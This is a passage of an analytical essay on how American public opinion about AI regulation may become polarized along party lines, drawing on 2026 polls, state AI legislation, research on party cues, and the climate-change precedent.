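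Many Republicans are unsure about Trump's handling of AI policy, though nearly all have an opinion of his overall performance. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president and 23 percent disapproved. On AI policy, 40 percent approved, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure. The results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), names neither the pollster nor a sponsor, so the figures deserve some caution.

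The same poll asked people whether they prioritised safety or innovation in AI, and which of the two they thought Trump prioritised. Among Republicans, 73 percent chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation. Only 42 percent thought Trump prioritised innovation, while 28 percent thought he prioritised safety and 30 percent didn't know. He had been attacking AI "doomers" online that week. If these figures are roughly right, more than half of Republicans had not yet learned his position, which was the first step in Lenz's panels.

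It is also unclear which party Americans trust more on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll reported by Rothschild put Republicans slightly ahead, but two weeks later Democrats led by 13 points in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, voters | Published 15 September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
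| AP-NORC, adults | 24–28 September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac, registered voters | Published 29 September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research, national sample | 1–5 October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The answer options explain part of this. Many of AP-NORC's respondents said they trusted neither party to do a good job, while Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Navigator asked about "Trump and Republicans" together. These differences don't obviously explain why Quinnipiac and the Times found such different leads. Many people probably have no settled view of which party is better on AI, so small changes in method can change which party leads.

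AI was also the least polarized of eight issues when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump beat in 2024, would have done a better job than he has. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought so. The gap was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. People who know little about AI policy can answer such a question based on what they think of the politicians.

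### Extinction risk and competition with China

Many Americans take seriously the idea that AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports a Politico poll from earlier that month in which 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. People can be concerned about a small risk, so neither figure shows that most Americans expect this to happen.

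Americans also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). However, when Politico asked whether slowing down would be acceptable if the United States might fall behind other countries, its respondents were split, and Trump's voters in particular prioritized keeping the lead.

Republicans are more likely to have taken this opinion from Trump than any other opinion on AI, because the parties divide over the same argument he uses against a slowdown. AP-NORC similarly found that the parties agreed on the importance of keeping AI under human control but differed over competition with other countries. But Republicans may already have cared more than Democrats about competing with China before Trump connected it to AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats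 supported export controls on AI software and hardware, the widest partisan gap in that survey. An earlier poll with Politico's question would help show whether the split over slowing down is new.

### What else could explain the changes?

News about AI is the most likely cause of the jump in worry in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the last Pew survey in which concern was still low. People had eight months to try it or read about it before the next survey. This would also explain why concern rose in both parties.

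But news and elite influence overlap. When the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, their call was both a news event and a message from elites, though not from a party. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who named AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 11 percent in August to 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. The company heads may have contributed to this increase, but so may other news at the time.

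Republicans' views of AI improved over the same weeks, but Trump may not have caused the change. In Navigator's polls, AI's net favourability among Republicans (the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one) rose from −1 in September to +15 on 1–5 October. Between the two polls, Trump hosted AI executives at a summit, argued that companies should regulate themselves and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". But 59 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the new name, and the Republican figure had already been +17 in December 2025. Republican opinion may have dipped temporarily in September and then returned to its usual level.

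Personal experience with AI is also linked to opinion. Frequent users were more likely to be hopeful than anxious, by 40 to 26 percent, while those who rarely or never used it were far more likely to be anxious, by 58 to 11 percent. Using AI may reassure people, or hopeful people may use it more. Pew found that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent between 2024 and February 2026, yet overall concern hardly changed. Experience could explain why the parties moved apart only if it affected Democrats and Republicans differently.

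Age could account for some of that difference. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while older adults' concern had mostly stopped rising by 2023. Young people lean Democratic, so their fears about jobs would make Democrats as a group more worried even if nobody paid attention to party leaders.

### Who changed their minds?

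The published polls show Republican opinion at separate times, not how individuals' views changed, so the 9-point fall in concern could have happened without anybody becoming less worried. If 59 of 100 Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2023, and nine of them then left the party while nine people who weren't concerned joined, the figure would fall to 50. Turnover is unlikely to have been that one-sided, but it could explain some of the fall.

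Pew may already have the data to check whether people's opinions on AI followed party leaders. It draws respondents from a standing panel of people who take surveys regularly, so some of them could have answered the question in both 2023 and 2025. AP-NORC also uses a standing panel. As in Lenz's studies, researchers would also need to know when each person learned Trump's position.

Under the RAS model, the Republicans who follow politics most closely should also be the first to move towards Trump. In Navigator's October poll, 71 percent of active news consumers were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60 percent of passive ones. This fits the assumption that attentive people receive more messages, but it doesn't show whether they accept them. To show that, a pollster would have to report opinions by party and political awareness together. If Republicans who know a lot about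 politics supported regulation as strongly as those who know little, it would be hard to argue that they were following Trump.

Trump's November talk of joint guardrails could provide another test, because he was signalling support for some restraint. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) covers a poll of 20–23 November, but approval of the meeting doesn't show whether people changed their minds about AI. Repeating Politico's September question about slowing down would be more useful. If Trump's voters became more willing to accept a slowdown while other voters' views didn't change, that would be better evidence of cue-taking than anything in the earlier polls.

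## What could split the public on AI, and can it be avoided?

Republican voters have heard more than one Republican position on AI. Trump mostly wants fewer rules, while governors, state legislators and members of Congress from his party have defended the states' power to make them. Democratic leaders want more regulation but disagree about what kind. These signals are mixed partly because AI affects policing, hiring, insurance, schools and war, and the parties have long disagreed about some of those subjects but hardly at all about others.

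### How a new issue becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied the years before the parties had clear positions on AI. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced how AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

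Legislators from both parties agreed on much. Overall, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to oversee AI. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favored formal government regulation, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. They also disagreed when a use of AI involved an older dispute. For example, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

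The votes on actual laws varied in a similar way:

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when employers use AI to review interview videos | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview | Some Republicans opposed |
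| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their own systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, with interim rules | Bipartisan, Republicans split |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who joins the debate, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. In Idaho, the definition of the problem mattered most. Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The trade association for bail companies, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft the bill. Business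 lobbying can therefore push Republicans towards regulation as well as away from it.

In Illinois, Republicans who had accepted a duty to inform applicants were less willing to support a different policy tool, which made businesses report data on race. In Colorado's 2021 debate, insurers and chambers of commerce opposed civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. That bill also covered schools, which made it harder to treat the debate as another argument about policing.

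The laws in each pair differ in several ways, so we can't tell from these cases which trigger was responsible. Colorado's insurance law regulated private companies and its facial recognition law regulated public bodies, and that difference alone might explain the Republican votes. The agreement may also have been shallow. Republicans could accept a light rule because it implied approval of the technology, while Democrats could accept it as a first step.

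Public attention to AI doesn't seem to polarize leaders by itself. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Republican officials became more supportive of regulation between 2022 and 2023, though they remained less supportive than Democrats.

### Divided Republicans, undecided Democrats

Republicans were already divided over state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on them from a budget bill. Trump's December 2025 order against such laws renewed the argument. The news outlet NOTUS obtained a memo in which Chapin Fay, a Republican strategist, advised the party's leaders in Congress not to tie themselves to an unpopular tech industry before the midterm elections. Fay's advice fits Zaller's claim that politicians worry about opinions voters could hold by the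 next election.

Several House Republicans told NOTUS that they thought states should be free to try their own rules, and that they didn't expect the order to lose the party votes or didn't care if it did. One of them, Byron Donalds of Florida, was Trump's preferred candidate for governor there by June 2026 and still disagreed with him about who should regulate AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). On the day Donalds spoke, Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI. The state's governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked the White House for possibly blocking state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*.

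Some Republicans in Congress took Trump's side when he berated the very idea of AI guardrails in September (Boudreaux, 2026, *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*). Much of the quarrel is about whether states or the federal government should make the rules, and a party can settle that without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. If Congress passed a national law that Trump and the governors could both accept, Republican voters might start to hear a single message.

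Democrats agree that AI should be regulated but disagree on how far to go. In June 2026 a bipartisan House group proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), published six days later, describes a party split between this kind of compromise and sweeping regulation, and says that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. The Verge reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to pause data center construction. House Democrats had a panel preparing AI policies in case they won a majority in November, so the party's midterm victory may push it towards a common position.

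A divided party sends a weak cue for two reasons. Its position is harder to learn, and in Lenz's panels, learning the party's position came before opinion change. Messages from the two factions also partly cancel out. Under the RAS model's formula, a Republican with three considerations in favour of regulating AI and two against would favour it 60 percent of the time. If this person accepts four more messages from a party united against regulation, the figure falls to 33 percent. If two of the four messages instead come from Republicans who support regulation, it falls only to 56 percent.

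### Winners and losers

Politicians who wanted to make AI a partisan issue could draw on differences in what people already believe about it. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom AI would help and whom it would harm. The questions covered prices, the quality of products, and whether AI would assist workers or replace them. The researchers then grouped respondents by their pattern of answers and found four sets of beliefs (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

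The survey found that a significant portion of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These beliefs predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. They already divided people along party lines.

The forecast that politicians could easily turn these beliefs into a political fight is reasonable, but a survey taken at one time can't test it. People might ignore a politician who tried, or both parties might promise to protect jobs. In *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026), Beatrice Magistro, one of the researchers, describes a new two-year project to track Americans' beliefs about AI at work. If the project shows beliefs changing after a party takes up the issue, that would be much better evidence for the forecast.

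### The climate precedent

Climate change is a technical issue that became partisan. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers when Gallup asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the share who said yes was more than 30 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

Republicans may have come to doubt climate science because they were reacting against Democrats. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula tested this idea in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) as an alternative to a common explanation, that conservative politicians, media and think tanks taught Republicans to doubt the science. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of public scepticism about climate change, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986, and used software to measure how often different kinds of messages appeared in news coverage. Scepticism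 followed the cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, including among Republicans. An online experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that the cues were a cause of scepticism.

The RAS model can explain this, since Republicans have a partisan reason to resist a warning from Al Gore but not to resist the same warning from an unknown scientist. The historical evidence is a correlation, however. Democratic leaders may have talked about climate change most when other things, such as proposals for expensive new policies, were also making Republicans sceptical.

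If Merkley and Stecula are right, Trump's opposition could turn Republicans against AI regulation, and so could prominent Democratic support, even if the Democrats made good arguments. The current Republican division offers some protection, because a Republican who hears DeSantis defend state AI laws has less reason to think of them as a Democratic cause. But climate policy once had prominent Republican supporters too. John McCain sponsored a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions in 2003 and still supported a cap as the party's presidential nominee in 2008, and the party turned against the idea soon afterwards.

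### When parties are far apart

Once leaders polarize, good arguments may become much less persuasive. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* with 646 Democrats and Republicans in spring 2011. The issues were offshore drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposal to let some young undocumented immigrants become citizens. Except for a comparison group, everyone read one argument for each policy and one against. Other people had judged beforehand which arguments were strong. On drilling, a strong argument in favour was that it would lower gas prices and create jobs, and a weak one against was that it would burden regulators.

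Some participants read only the arguments. Others also read that Republicans in Congress tended to favour drilling and Democrats tended to oppose it. In one version, the parties were not far apart and each had members on both sides, while in another they were far apart and nearly all members of each party agreed with one another.

When the parties were described as close, Democrats who read the strong argument for drilling and the weak one against it became 15 percent more supportive than the comparison group, even though Republicans endorsed the strong argument. When the parties were described as polarized, Democrats who read the same arguments became 13 percent less supportive. Republicans reacted the same way when the stronger argument came from Democrats. People who read about polarized parties also rated their own side's argument as better, whether it was the strong one or the weak one.

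The 28-point swing is probably not a reliable guide to the size of the effect, because the text had thirteen versions and only about 25 Democrats would have read each one. The DREAM Act results followed the same pattern, but they are not an independent check, because the same people read the same version on both issues. A much larger experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand is another reason for caution. It found that arguments worked about as well when people knew that their leader disagreed. But it tested what happens when one leader takes the other side, whereas Druckman and colleagues varied how far apart the parties were.

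On AI, the parties currently look more like the version of the experiment in which each party had members on both sides. If the experiment is a fair guide, evidence about AI's risks is more likely to persuade people now than it would be if each party united around a position.

### Messengers outside the parties

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied what people hear about a party leader's position on an AI policy. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which told some Americans that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had. Learning about the deception increased support for stricter AI regulation but did not significantly lower people's opinion of the party responsible. This experiment tested reactions to what parties do with AI, and someone could dislike a deceptive advertisement without adopting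 any leader's view of regulation.

No one has yet repeated Barber and Pope's experiment on AI, but it would be easy to do because Trump has now both attacked guardrails and spoken in favour of some.

Researchers also know little about which messengers the public believes on AI, but there is more evidence about legislators. When Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups worth listening to on AI's ethical and social implications, both parties put academics second on average. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. In an earlier field experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed thousands of state legislators about AI and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information. The experiment measured whether legislators followed up on the emails, not whether they believed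 them.

The head of an AI company who calls for a slowdown seems to be speaking against the company's interests, which could make the warning more believable. But strict rules can also hurt smaller competitors, and listeners who think of that may trust the warning less. Few Americans know these executives well enough to have a firm view of them, so people may judge the message by how they already feel about tech companies.

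Pope Leo XIV, who devoted his first encyclical to AI in 2026, has followers in both parties, but the response to an earlier encyclical suggests that this may not be enough to prevent a partisan split. Pope Francis called for action on climate change in 2015, and *Cross-Pressuring Conservative Catholics?* (Li and colleagues, 2016) found that liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about the climate, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also gave the Pope less credibility on climate change. The study compared people who had and hadn't heard of the encyclical, so it doesn't prove that the Pope changed anyone's mind. The parties had also been divided on climate for years by 2015, whereas Leo wrote about AI before they had settled their positions on it.

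A party's cue can also lose influence when people hear that donors and lobbyists were behind it. In Robison's experiments on lobbying, which covered air traffic control and state taxes, people became about 8 percentage points more supportive of a policy when they learned that their party backed it. Suggesting that donors and lobbyists were behind the party's position cut that effect roughly in half. It made little difference whether the lobbyists were companies or labour unions, even though Democrats trust unions more and Republicans trust companies more. A fourth experiment, which repeated one of the earlier ones, found no significant reduction, though the average reduction across all four was still about half. In two of the experiments, some people instead read that the party had consulted experts and the public, which generally made them more likely to adopt the party's position.

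News about AI lobbying is easy to find. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by people in the AI industry, and Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, have both spent money on candidates' races. Voters who hear about this may discount what their own party tells them about AI. That would limit Trump's influence on Republicans, but it could also hurt politicians who support regulation, since they also have wealthy backers.

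### Should advocates seek a mass movement?

People who want stronger AI safeguards disagree about whether to involve the public. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that advocates could not steer a popular movement. He expected it to attract people with many different complaints about AI, and politicians to respond to those complaints instead of the narrower demands of safety experts. Others worry mainly that a loud campaign would tie the issue to one party.

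Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, takes the opposite view in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023). Elmore argues that the AI safety field has neglected public campaigning, which she calls the "outside game", and that it could complement the "inside game" of working with officials and companies. According to The Verge, Brad Carson of Public First Action believes that public opinion is on his side and that now is the time to resist efforts to block state regulation.

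The case for staying quiet depends on whether insiders can win strong enough rules while most people aren't paying attention. The early state laws offer some evidence that they can, because several passed with votes from both parties. But most of those laws required little more than disclosure, and AI companies have since become better organised lobbyists.

The case for public pressure depends on politicians fearing voters enough to act. Fay's memo suggests that some do, and so does the states' record. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. Most voters also wanted more regulation from Washington, but this had not led to a federal law, and in September Basu judged federal consensus almost unimaginable that year (*Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026).

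Opposition to data centers is evidence for both sides. It had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects by the count The Verge cites, so public pressure can get results. But opponents mostly talk about water and land, as Leicht's argument would predict, and blocking one data center does not make the AI systems in others safer.

Those who would avoid a movement assume that public campaigning would split the parties. But Merkley and Stecula's evidence is about the prominence of party leaders, and a campaign led by people from both parties might not have the same effect. Those who want a movement assume either that they can prevent a split or that they can win despite one. Climate policy shows that winning despite a split is possible. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes, though a Republican Congress repealed much of it three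 years later.
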